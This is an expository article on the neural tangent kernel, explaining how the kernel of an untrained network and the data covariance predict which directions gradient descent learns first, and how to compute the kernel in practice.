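# The neural tangent kernel at initialisation: how data covariance shapes what a network learns first

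## How a training step changes a network's outputs

The neural tangent kernel takes two inputs to a neural network and measures how strongly a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* as a way to study training through the network's outputs instead of its parameters, whose behaviour is much harder to follow. Researchers can compute the kernel from the untrained network and use it, together with a few statistics of the data, to predict which parts of a task the network will learn first, when it will learn them, and roughly when these predictions will stop holding.

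### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A network is a function f(x) with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output here is a single number. Most networks are made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of units in a layer is its width, m. Training starts from random parameters, so an untrained network is a random function.

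Training uses n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The squared loss is half the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/2n) [(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)²]

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss L rises with each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts η∇L from the parameter vector θ, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. The residual rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the remaining error on example i, the target minus the network's output.

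If every input coordinate averages zero over the data, the data covariance Σ is the d × d matrix of average products of pairs of coordinates. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal directions of the data, and the eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the variances along them. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together, so the direction that brightens the whole picture has far more variance than the direction of a fine checkerboard pattern.

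### One step on one example

Suppose the network takes a single step on one example (x′, y′), with loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². By the chain rule the gradient of this loss is −r′∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) collects the derivatives of the output on x′ with respect to every parameter. The step therefore moves the parameters by

Δθ = η r′ ∇f(x′)

Now take any other input x. A small move Δθ changes f(x) by about ∇f(x)·Δθ: each parameter's move, times the sensitivity of f(x) to that parameter, added up over all parameters. Substituting the move above gives

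change in f(x) = η r′ K(x, x′) + terms of order η², where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

A training step on x′ changes the network's output on x by the product of the step size, the error on x′, and the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), which measures how strongly a step on one input affects the output on the other. If both outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, K is large and positive, and correcting the output on x′ moves the output on x in the same direction. If they depend on different parameters, K is near zero and the step barely changes the output on x.

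*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats the kernel as a model-specific measure of similarity between inputs and illustrates this with handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a "4", the network gave more probability to the label 4 when shown a "9", which looks rather like a 4. Its output on a "0" hardly changed.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so K(x, x′) is the ordinary dot product x·x′ and the terms of order η² vanish. These terms do not vanish in general. One example is the two-parameter network f(x) = a·w·x, where x is a single number. Its derivatives with respect to a and w are wx and ax, so K(x, x′) = (a² + w²)xx′. If a = w = 1 and the network takes a step on x′ = 1 with target 2, the residual is 1. For the input x = 2 the kernel is 4, so with η = 0.1 the predicted rise in the output is 0.4. The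 step moves both parameters to 1.1, and the output rises by 0.42, from 2 to 2.42. With η = 0.01 the predicted rise is 0.04 and the actual rise is 0.0402, so making the step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller.

The larger step also raises the kernel value K(2, 1) from its initial 4 to 4.84, so a second step with the same residual will have more influence than the first did. This change from the kernel's initial value is called kernel drift.

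### Training on all the examples

With the averaged loss, each example contributes its own push, and the pushes add. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, with t counting steps, the output on any input x obeys

df(x)/dt = (η/n) [K(x, x₁) r₁ + … + K(x, xₙ) rₙ]

This is the function-space equation. Halverson (2026) derives it in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* and explains that it looks hopeless to use because the kernel sums over every parameter, depends on the random initial parameters, and changes during training. The last difficulty is the serious one. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives an equation for the kernel's rate of change, which involves second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Those derivatives generally change too and need their own equation, so the system of equations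 does not close.

### The linearised network

A way out is to hold the gradients at their initial values. The linearised network is the first-order expansion of f around the initial parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

The linearised model is linear in the parameters but usually not in the inputs, because ∇f₀(x) depends on x through the network's nonlinearities. The two-parameter network above is instead linear in x and nonlinear in its parameters. Since the linearised model's gradients never change, its kernel stays equal to the initial kernel K₀.

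For squared loss the training of this model has an exact solution, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, set out for both training inputs and new ones. Write r for the vector of the n residuals and H for the n × n matrix with entries K₀(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. On the training inputs the function-space equation becomes dr/dt = −ηHr, so

r(t) = e^(−ηHt) r(0)

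For a new input x, let k(x) be the vector of the kernel values K₀(x, xᵢ). Adding up the pushes over time gives, when H is invertible,

f_lin(x) at time t = f₀(x) + (1/n) k(x)·H⁻¹(I − e^(−ηHt)) r(0)

where I is the identity matrix. Nobody needs to run gradient descent to evaluate this: the initial outputs, the initial kernel and the targets suffice. As t grows the exponential dies away, the model fits every training target, and what remains is kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts by weighting the training examples according to a fixed kernel.

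The exponential of a matrix is easier to read one eigenvector at a time. H is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are at right angles to one another and any residual splits into parts along them. If cₖ is the part along vₖ and λₖ the eigenvalue, then

cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) e^(−ηλₖt)

Each part shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. A part with ten times the eigenvalue halves in a tenth of the time, and a part with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. For the linear model w·x, the non-zero eigenvalues of H are exactly the variances γ₁, γ₂, … of the data, so the data covariance determines the relative rates. Replacing the n examples with the whole data distribution turns the eigenvectors into functions of x, called modes.

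Suppose a network is trained on two similar inputs, with K₀ equal to 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two. H then has one eigenvector in which both outputs move together, with eigenvalue 0.9, and one in which they move in opposite directions, with eigenvalue 0.1. Let the targets be 1 and 0, and let both outputs start at 0. By ηt = 2 the outputs are about 0.51 and 0.33. The network has nearly learned the average of the two targets but little of the difference between them. The second output was correct at the start but has moved away from its target, because training that raises the first output also raises the second. By ηt = 20 the outputs are about 0.93 and 0.07.

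The eigenvalue determines what fraction of a part the network learns in a given time. The distance the outputs move also depends on cₖ(0), the initial amount of that part in the targets. A direction with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if the targets do not vary along it, so predicting what a network learns first requires both numbers.

With a finite step size η, the factor (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ replaces the exponential. The order of learning stays the same as long as η is small compared with 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. If η exceeds 2/λ₁, the error along its eigenvector grows instead of shrinking.

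### The infinite-width result of 2018

Jacot and colleagues proved that very wide networks resemble their linearisations, so the analysis above is relevant to real networks. They studied fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution and divided each unit's weighted sum by the square root of the previous layer's width. They proved two results in the limit where the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another.

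In the limit of infinite width, the initial kernel is no longer random. Different draws of the parameters give different functions but the same kernel, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. The kernel also stays at that limit over any fixed stretch of training time on squared loss. The theorem for this second result assumes a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, though Jacot and colleagues thought the assumption only made the proof easier. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) contains a proof that a wide but finite ReLU network, once fully trained, makes essentially the same prediction as kernel regression on any given input.

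In a very wide layer, many parameters contribute to the output, so each needs to move only slightly for the output to change by a useful amount. These small moves barely change the gradients, so the kernel can stay nearly constant while the network learns.

In the 2018 paper, Jacot and colleagues tested this at finite width. Using points on a circle as inputs, they compared four-layer networks of width 500 and width 10,000 before training and after 200 steps. The kernel of the narrower networks had visibly grown, while that of the wider ones stayed almost fixed. They then tested how the residual decays along each eigenvector, using 512 handwritten digits. The three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so with a fixed kernel and a learning rate of 1 the corresponding parts of the residual should halve in about 15, 640 and 890 steps. The first eigenvalue is so much larger because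 its part of the residual is nearly a constant shift of all outputs. They chose targets that differed from the initial outputs only along the second eigenvector, so the theory predicts that the outputs move straight towards the target and the residual decays exponentially. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones followed that path more closely. The narrow ones also reached the target sooner than the theory predicts, perhaps because their kernels grew during training, which acts like a higher learning rate.

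### Exact at the start, approximate afterwards

The initial kernel is informative about networks of any width, not only the enormously wide ones in the 2018 theorem. At the first instant of training, the function-space equation with the initial kernel gives the exact rate at which each output starts to move. This follows from the chain rule, so it holds for a network with ten units as well as for one with ten million, provided the output is differentiable at the initial parameters. Using the same kernel later in training is an approximation that may be good or bad, and width matters only for how good it is.

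The predicted change in outputs is exact only if it uses the empirical kernel, computed from the actual network. Using the infinite-width kernel instead introduces an error from the first step, because the kernels of finite networks vary around the infinite-width limit. Even the empirical kernel gives an exact prediction only at the instant it is computed. If the kernel changes a great deal within a few steps, the prediction may become inaccurate before the network has learned anything noticeable.

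Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) make the same distinction in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Any smooth model and its linearisation follow nearby paths early in training, and they use the name lazy training only for the "less expected situation" in which the paths stay close until training stops. In the lazy regime, then, kernel drift is negligible throughout training. In the feature-learning regime, which some authors call rich, the kernel and the hidden layers' responses to the inputs change substantially to suit the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the kernel in this regime as evolving toward the target function, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

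Whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its width. Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy if the size of the initial residual, times the size of the second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, is much smaller than the squared size of the first derivatives. Multiplying the output by a large constant α makes the ratio of these two quantities fall like 1/α, as long as the initial output stays near zero, so almost any model can be made lazy. By contrast, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that dividing the final layer's sum by the width, instead of its square root, gives networks that learn features even at infinite width.

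Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both regimes in a single small network. The network has 200 ReLU units and two-dimensional inputs, and it is trained to match a target network of three units. With an output multiplier of 30, the loss fell while the weights barely moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew much larger and gathered around the directions of the three target units.

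## Computing the kernel of an untrained network

Computing the initial kernel requires only gradients and dot products, not training. The main practical difficulty is the size of the resulting matrix. A second difficulty is that several choices, such as how to scale the weights, change the kernel and therefore its predictions, while leaving the untrained network's outputs looking much the same.

### From gradients to a matrix

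Computing the kernel requires n inputs, usually a random sample of the training data, scaled exactly as they will be in training, and one draw of the network's parameters from their starting distribution. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives the derivative of the network's output on each input with respect to every parameter. The gradient for each input forms one row of an n × p matrix J, where p is the number of parameters. The kernel matrix is K₀ = JJᵀ, and the eigenvalues of H = K₀/n set the rates of learning.

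A classifier has one output per class. With C outputs, J has a row for every combination of input and output, so the kernel matrix has nC rows and nC columns. For 10,000 inputs and 10 outputs, the matrix is 100,000 by 100,000. Its ten billion entries take up about 40 GB in single precision. If the network has ten million parameters, J would take up 4 TB. A program can avoid storing all of J by working through the network one layer at a time, because the kernel is a sum of contributions from the layers. The dot products would still take about 10¹⁷ multiplications.

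Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, reduce this cost by using the structure of the gradients. In a fully connected layer, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight from unit i to unit j is aᵢδⱼ, where aᵢ is the activity of unit i and δⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to unit j's weighted sum. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

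(a·a′)(δ·δ′)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The method could handle fully connected networks up to eight times wider than the alternatives could. For large image classifiers with 1,000 outputs, it was often the only method that could compute the full kernel.

### Kernel-vector products

Many uses of the kernel need only its product with some vector v, and this is much cheaper to compute than the kernel itself:

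K₀v = J(Jᵀv)

The product Jᵀv is the gradient of the sum of all the outputs weighted by the entries of v, and one backward pass over the data computes it. This gradient is a direction u in parameter space, and Ju is the rate at which each output changes as the parameters move along u. Forward-mode automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives while evaluating the network, gives Ju in one more pass. Each pass takes about as long as evaluating the network on the data. In the example above, u takes up about 40 MB and v about 0.4 MB, and the computation never forms the 40 GB matrix.

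If v is the vector of initial residuals, the product K₀v gives the rate at which every output starts to move, up to the factor η/n. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by K₀ turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Refinements of this method find the leading few eigenvectors together, which matter most for predicting early learning.

### Cheaper approximations

Much of the size of a classifier's kernel comes from the number of outputs the classifier has. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, replace the C outputs with one, their sum divided by √C. They compute an n × n kernel from this single output and use it for every class, as if training one output had no effect on the others. This shrinks the 40 GB matrix to 400 MB. It shrinks the kernel for the full CIFAR-10 training set, which has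 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, from 1.8 TB to 18 GB in double precision.

The approximation works because the output weights of an untrained network are independent random draws, so the scaled sum of the outputs has the same distribution as any one of them. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that its relative error at initialisation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. The approximation loses the interactions between classes, which they found to be substantial in most networks of practical width. Its smallest eigenvalues can also be far from the true ones. In one convolutional network the true smallest eigenvalue was close to zero while the approximate one was above 0.001, so the approximation would greatly underestimate how long the network takes to learn the slowest part. The guarantee covers only untrained networks. During training the difference between the two kernels grew, but kernel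 regression with each gave increasingly similar predictions.

Random projection reduces the number of parameters instead. If z is a vector of p independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the matrix (Jz)(Jz)ᵀ equals JJᵀ on average. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) analyses averages of independent random matrices whose mean is the kernel. The typical error of such an average falls with the square root of the number of matrices. An average of s matrices of the form (Jz)(Jz)ᵀ has at most s non-zero eigenvalues, so it may capture the leading directions but cannot capture all the slow ones. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) first condenses the data into a smaller set of inputs, and presents this as a complement to random projection.

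### The empirical kernel or the infinite-width kernel

Everything so far concerns the empirical kernel, which exists for any network whose output is differentiable in its parameters. The same code works for all such networks. The infinite-width kernel, by contrast, needs a separate formula for each architecture. Novak and colleagues list common components for which no closed formula is available, including max-pooling, the tanh nonlinearity and the usual form of attention.

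Where a formula for the infinite-width kernel exists, it can save a great deal of computation. For fully connected networks, the amount of computation depends on neither the width nor the number of outputs. For convolutional networks with pooling, the formula can be slow to evaluate, since the time grows with the square of the number of pixels. Novak and colleagues recommend the empirical kernel for questions about a specific finite network, where it also tends to predict training better. The infinite-width kernel is better suited to questions about an architecture in general, and its formula shows which properties of the inputs matter.

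### A two-layer ReLU network

The simplest useful case is a network with one hidden layer and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√m) [a₁φ(w₁·x/√d) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x/√d)]

Here φ is the ReLU, and every aⱼ and every entry of every wⱼ is an independent standard normal draw. The derivative with respect to aⱼ is φ(wⱼ·x/√d)/√m. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼφ′(wⱼ·x/√d)x/√(md), where φ′ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs and adding them up gives two averages over the hidden units:

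K₀(x, x′) = average of φ(wⱼ·x/√d) φ(wⱼ·x′/√d) + (x·x′/d) × average of aⱼ² over units active on both inputs, counting the other units as zero

The first average comes from the output weights and the second from the input weights. As the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) explain, the law of large numbers makes such averages settle at their expected values as m grows. Lee and colleagues give the expected values for the ReLU in terms of the angle ψ between the inputs. Two inputs activate the same unit with probability (π − ψ)/2π, and the total is

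K∞(x, x′) = (|x||x′|/2πd) [sin ψ + 2(π − ψ) cos ψ]

With d = 4, the inputs x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and x′ = (1, 1, 1, −1) both have length 2 and their dot product is 2, so cos ψ = 0.5 and ψ is 60 degrees. The output weights contribute 0.304 and the input weights 0.167, so the kernel between x and x′ is 0.471. The kernel between x and itself is 1. A training step on x′ therefore changes the output on x by about 47% as much as a step on x with the same residual would. For inputs at right angles the kernel is 0.159, so a step on one still changes the output on the other, unlike in a linear model.

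For this pair of inputs, the standard deviation of the kernel across random draws is about 1.02/√m at width m, which is 0.10 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. At width 100, the infinite-width formula could easily be wrong by a fifth for a particular network.

Lee and colleagues give a recursion for deeper networks. Each new layer multiplies the kernel of the layers below by a factor that measures how often its units respond to both inputs, and adds a term for its own weights.

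### Parameterisation and learning rates

A parameterisation specifies how a network divides the scale of each weight between the random draw and a fixed multiplier. The network above uses the NTK parameterisation, with weights of variance 1 and multipliers of 1/√d and 1/√m. Most practical code uses the standard parameterisation, which has no multipliers and draws the input weights with variance 1/d and the output weights with variance 1/m. The two networks have the same distribution of outputs before training, but their gradients differ because changing a weight by a given amount changes the output more when no multiplier shrinks it. The mean-field parameterisation keeps weights of variance 1 but divides the final sum by m instead of √m.

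For the same pair of inputs and a width of 1,000, the expected values are:

| Parameterisation | K₀(x, x′) | K₀(x, x) | Ratio | Typical size of initial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 0.471 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Standard | 305 | 502 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Mean-field | 0.000471 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.022 |

An overall factor in the kernel is harmless, because a change in the learning rate can cancel it. This is why *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) finds that the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/m in the standard parameterisation but stays constant in the NTK one. The learning rate cannot cancel the change in the ratio from 0.47 to 0.61, so that change affects what the network learns. In the standard parameterisation the kernel for this pair is 0.304m + 0.167d, so with m = 1,000 and d = 4 the input weights contribute only 0.2% of it.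 Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, show that with one shared learning rate the first layer and the biases do not train at all in the infinite-width limit. That limit can mislead about networks of ordinary size. With m still 1,000, the input weights would contribute about 30% of the kernel for images of 784 pixels at the same angle and scale.

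*On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) proposes a limit that avoids this problem. Each width is a realistic baseline times a common growing factor, which gives a finite kernel that stays closer to the behaviour of ordinary networks.

Giving each layer its own learning rate has a similar effect. If layer l has learning rate ηₗ and contributes Kₗ to the kernel, the outputs respond to the sum of ηₗKₗ over the layers. Freezing a layer removes its term. Lee and colleagues use this to translate between parameterisations. A standard network trains exactly like an NTK-parameterised one in which each weight matrix has a learning rate proportional to the number of inputs to its layer.

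The mean-field network needs a learning rate m times larger to learn at the same speed. With that adjustment, its initial kernel is the same as in the NTK parameterisation, even though the mean-field network learns features at any width. So one cannot tell from the initial kernel alone how long it will remain valid. The maximal-update parameterisation extends the mean-field scaling to deep networks, and Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, describe it as maximising feature learning.

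### The output before training

Training depends on the residuals, which include the network's random initial output. In the example, this output has a typical size of 0.71 at any width under the NTK parameterisation, which is comparable to targets of 1 and −1. Part of early training therefore removes the random output, and a prediction based on the targets alone would not account for this.

Part of the network's random initial output, f₀, also survives training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, show that under a fixed kernel the fully trained network equals the network that training from a zero initial output would give, plus a remainder. The remainder is f₀ minus the kernel regression fit to its values on the training inputs. It is zero on those inputs but generally not elsewhere, and on average it increases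 the error on new inputs. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) likens the initial output to noise in the labels.

Paired initialisation removes it. Take two copies g of the network, with parameters θ and θ′ that start out equal, and define

f(x) = [g(x; θ) − g(x; θ′)]/√2

The output is then exactly zero at the start. The gradient is ∇g/√2 for the first copy and −∇g/√2 for the second. In the dot product for two inputs, the minus signs cancel and the two halves add up to the kernel of a single copy. The copies' weights diverge once training begins. Zhang and colleagues tested the pairing on Boston house prices, with 400 houses for training and 106 for testing. The paired network trained faster and had a much smaller test error.

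Some simpler remedies change the kernel. Setting all the output weights to zero removes the contribution of the input weights, which would leave 0.304 of the 0.471 in the example. Duplicating only the last hidden layer, with opposite output weights, changes the kernel of a two-layer network only by a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues show that in deeper networks it doubles the contribution of the last two layers and removes that of all the earlier ones. Subtracting the initial output preserves the kernel. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use this method, which requires keeping the initial parameters in memory and evaluating the original network alongside the trained one.

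### How the optimiser enters

With plain gradient descent on all the examples, the first step is Δθ = (η/n)Jᵀr, and the outputs change by about JΔθ = (η/n)JJᵀr. Some optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, before taking the step. The outputs then change by

(η/n) JPJᵀr

If P is fixed, the earlier analysis still applies with JPJᵀ in place of the kernel. Giving each layer its own learning rate corresponds to a P that is diagonal and constant within each layer. A preconditioner can also be chosen to change the order of learning. *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks* (2023) constructs one that speeds up learning along the slow eigenvectors. With this P, an infinitely wide network trained to completion still reaches the same final function as it would under gradient descent.

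Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, is also easy to include. Lee and colleagues show that the linearised network keeps the same kernel, and a fraction of each output's last change carries over into the next. The parts of the residual along the kernel's eigenvectors still evolve separately, but at different rates than without momentum.

Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, is harder to handle. It divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) represents this scaling as a diagonal matrix P that changes at each step. The gradient sizes depend on the residuals as well as the network, so the inputs and initial parameters alone are not enough to compute P.

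The difficulty is clearest at the first step, when Adam has seen only one gradient. It divides each component by its own size, and as Yang and Littwin note, essentially only the sign is left. The outputs change by about η J sign(Jᵀr). Doubling every residual would double a gradient-descent step but leave this one unchanged. The step for several examples together is also no longer the sum of the steps for each example alone. Suppose a network has two parameters, and two examples contribute (3, −1) and (−1, 2) to Jᵀr. The sum is (2, 1), so Adam raises both parameters by η. Separate sign steps for the two examples would be η(1, −1) and η(−1, 1), which cancel.

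For a single example (x′, y′), *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) derives a modified kernel, ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)), which multiplies the sign of the residual. Swapping x and x′ generally changes the kernel's value, so it lacks the symmetry that the eigenvector analysis relies on. For larger batches, Yang and Littwin obtain an infinite-width limit in which the outputs still follow a closed equation, but the equation is nonlinear in the residuals.

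The first change in the outputs is still easy to predict under any optimiser. One can compute the parameter step Δθ that the optimiser would take and then find JΔθ with a single forward-mode pass. For Adam, this predicts the first step but gives no fixed eigenvalues from which to predict the rest of training.

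## Predicting the first changes from the data covariance

The simplest kernel that still responds to the inputs is a constant times their dot product:

K(x, x′) = k x·x′

The linear model w·x has this kernel with k = 1. Hacohen and Weinshall proved in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) that a wide enough linear network with L layers starts training like a single linear layer with a learning rate L times larger, so it initially has approximately this kernel with k = L. Hu, Xiao and colleagues proved in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) that some nonlinear networks also start with nearly this kernel, apart from an added constant, which makes it a useful guide to nonlinear networks too. Under this kernel, the input–target covariance b and the data covariance Σ are enough to predict everything the network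 learns.

### The covariance equation

Suppose the inputs average zero and paired initialisation makes the output start at zero on every input. Each training example changes the output on x in proportion to k(x·xᵢ)rᵢ. The sum of these changes is always the dot product of x with some vector, so the output has the form f(x) = β·x throughout training, and the d numbers in β describe the whole function.

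Let t now be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so that η drops out. The function-space equation becomes

dβ/dt = (k/n) [r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ]

Replacing each residual rᵢ with yᵢ − β·xᵢ splits the right-hand side into two averages. The average of yᵢxᵢ is b, and the average of xᵢ(xᵢ·β) is Σβ. Therefore

dβ/dt = k(b − Σβ)

*Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1990) used this equation to work out how long a single linear unit takes to train.

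At the start β is zero, so the first change is kb, which points along the input–target covariance. A little later,

β(t) ≈ ktb − ½k²t²Σb

The data covariance enters on its own only in the second term, which corrects the first. Narovlansky and Hanin (2026), in *Early learning in large residual networks*, interpret the first step as fitting the targets as if all the inputs had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, and later steps as correcting for the overlaps between them. For example, suppose two inputs of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2 and targets of 1 and 0, and the step size would fit either example exactly if it were alone. The first step gives outputs of 1 and 0.2. The second step lowers the 0.2 to 0, which also lowers the first output to 0.96.

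### Solving for each principal direction

Along a principal direction uⱼ, multiplying by Σ just means multiplying by the variance γⱼ. Writing βⱼ and bⱼ for the parts of β and b along uⱼ gives a separate equation for each direction, dβⱼ/dt = k(bⱼ − γⱼβⱼ), with the solution

βⱼ(t) = (bⱼ/γⱼ) (1 − e^(−kγⱼt))

The ratio bⱼ/γⱼ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient, which training converges to. The factor after it is the share of this coefficient that the network has fitted by time t. This share reaches one half at t = 0.69/(kγⱼ). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) give the same formula for the share in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. If the data do not vary along a direction, γⱼ and bⱼ are both zero and the coefficient stays at zero.

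The variance sets the rate because the gradient for βⱼ contains the input's component along uⱼ twice. An error in βⱼ produces a residual proportional to that component, and the gradient multiplies the residual by the component again. Averaged over the data, the squared component is the variance.

Take k = 1, three principal directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and a target whose true coefficients are all 1. Then b = (4, 1, 0.25), and the solution gives:

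| Variance | Half-time | Initial rate of change of the coefficient | Initial root-mean-square rate of change of the output | Share fitted at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 2.77 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 12% |

The directions differ more in how fast they change the output than in how fast their coefficients grow. A typical input extends 2 units along the strongest direction (the square root of the variance there), so a coefficient growing at a rate of 4 changes the output at a rate of 8. Along the weakest direction, a typical input extends only half a unit, and the output changes at a rate of 0.125. At the start, nearly all the change in the network's outputs therefore comes from the strongest direction, even though the target's three coefficients are equal in size.

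By t = 0.5 the loss has fallen 88%, from 2.625 to 0.32, but the network has fitted only 12% of the weakest coefficient. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* that the loss weights each squared coefficient error by the variance of the data along its direction, so a model can have a small loss and still be badly wrong along low-variance directions.

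Gradient descent takes finite steps, but it stays close to the continuous-time solution when the learning rate is small. Ali and colleagues bound the gap over a fixed training time by a quantity proportional to the step size. In the example, 50 steps with η = 0.01 fit 87.0% of the strongest coefficient, compared with 86.5% in continuous time. Large learning rates can change the order in which the directions are learned, as *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) explains. With η = 0.48, just below the limit of 0.5 at which training becomes unstable, each step multiplies the errors along the three directions by −0.92, 0.52 and 0.88. The error along the strongest direction now changes sign at every step and shrinks the most slowly.

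### From directions to individual inputs

People usually want to know when a network will get a particular example right. Its residual follows from the solution for the coefficients:

rᵢ(t) = eᵢ + the sum over j of (bⱼ/γⱼ) (uⱼ·xᵢ) e^(−kγⱼt)

Here eᵢ is the residual of the best linear fit, and it never shrinks under this kernel. For each direction with nonzero variance, the formula multiplies the final coefficient, the input's component along that direction, and the fraction not yet fitted.

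In the three-direction example, an input 2 units long along the strongest direction has a target of 2, and an input half a unit long along the weakest has a target of 0.5. These targets are also the initial residuals. The first residual starts four times as large as the second, but the two are equal at t = 0.37, and after that the first is smaller. By t = 0.5, the first is 0.27 and the second is 0.44.

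Most inputs are mixtures, and their outputs can move away from a correct starting value, as in the earlier example of two similar inputs. The input u₁ − u₂ has a target of 0, but the network learns the coefficient of u₁ faster than that of u₂, so the output rises to 0.47 at about t = 0.46 before returning towards 0.

In the same equations, example i changes the output on x at a rate of k(x·xᵢ)rᵢ/n, so ten copies of an example have ten times the effect of one. Lengthening an input makes its dot product with any input that isn't orthogonal to it larger in magnitude, and under a linear target it does the same to the initial residual. In b and Σ, ten copies of an example count as much as one copy with its input and target both multiplied by √10, or about 3.2. If 99 of 100 training inputs are copies of one unit vector and the last is a unit vector at right angles to it, the network learns the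 common input 99 times faster than the rare one.

An example that the network learns early may not be easy in any other sense. If one input coordinate is a length, recording it in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which can move it from last to first in the order of learning without changing the task. Hacohen and Weinshall assign each image a "critical principal component", the number of leading principal directions that a linear classifier needs to classify it correctly. A person might find a photograph of a barely visible dog very hard to classify, but the classifier could need only a few directions if the photograph is bright and bright pictures in the data tend to show dogs.

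### What the target contributes

The rates kγⱼ depend only on the inputs, so Hacohen and Weinshall describe the data covariance as blind to the labels. The targets enter only through b, and if bⱼ = 0, the coefficient βⱼ stays at zero however large the variance in that direction. For example, overall brightness may be the direction with the most variance in a set of photographs, but if the cats and dogs are equally bright on average, the coefficient for brightness stays at zero as a network learns to tell them apart.

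A direction only weakly related to the target can still dominate early learning if the data vary enough along it. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, study data with one strong direction, called a spike, and equal variance along all the others. In one of their simulations, the variance is 21 along the spike and 1 along every other direction. The true coefficient vector has length 1 and a component of only 0.3 along the spike, so the two are about 73 degrees apart. Multiplying the coefficients by the variances gives b, which has a component of 6.3 along the spike and 0.95 at right angles to it. The first change therefore points within 9 degrees of the spike, and the network starts by learning the smaller component of the true coefficient vector.

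Watanabe and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network from very small weights, so its kernel grew during training and the timetable above does not apply. Its weights still grew along b first, then turned sharply towards the true coefficients.

The order in which a model learns can depend on its training inputs rather than on the target. Ainslie and colleagues show this with the Poisson equation, which in one dimension turns the forces on a stretched string into the string's shape. The equation strongly damps fine ripples, so the tenth wave in the force pattern appears in the shape about a hundred times weaker than a first wave of the same strength. A linear model trained on force patterns with equal variance in every wave nevertheless learns all the waves at the same rate. If only the training patterns change, to smooth ones whose variance falls as the fourth power of the wave's number,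 the tenth wave takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first.

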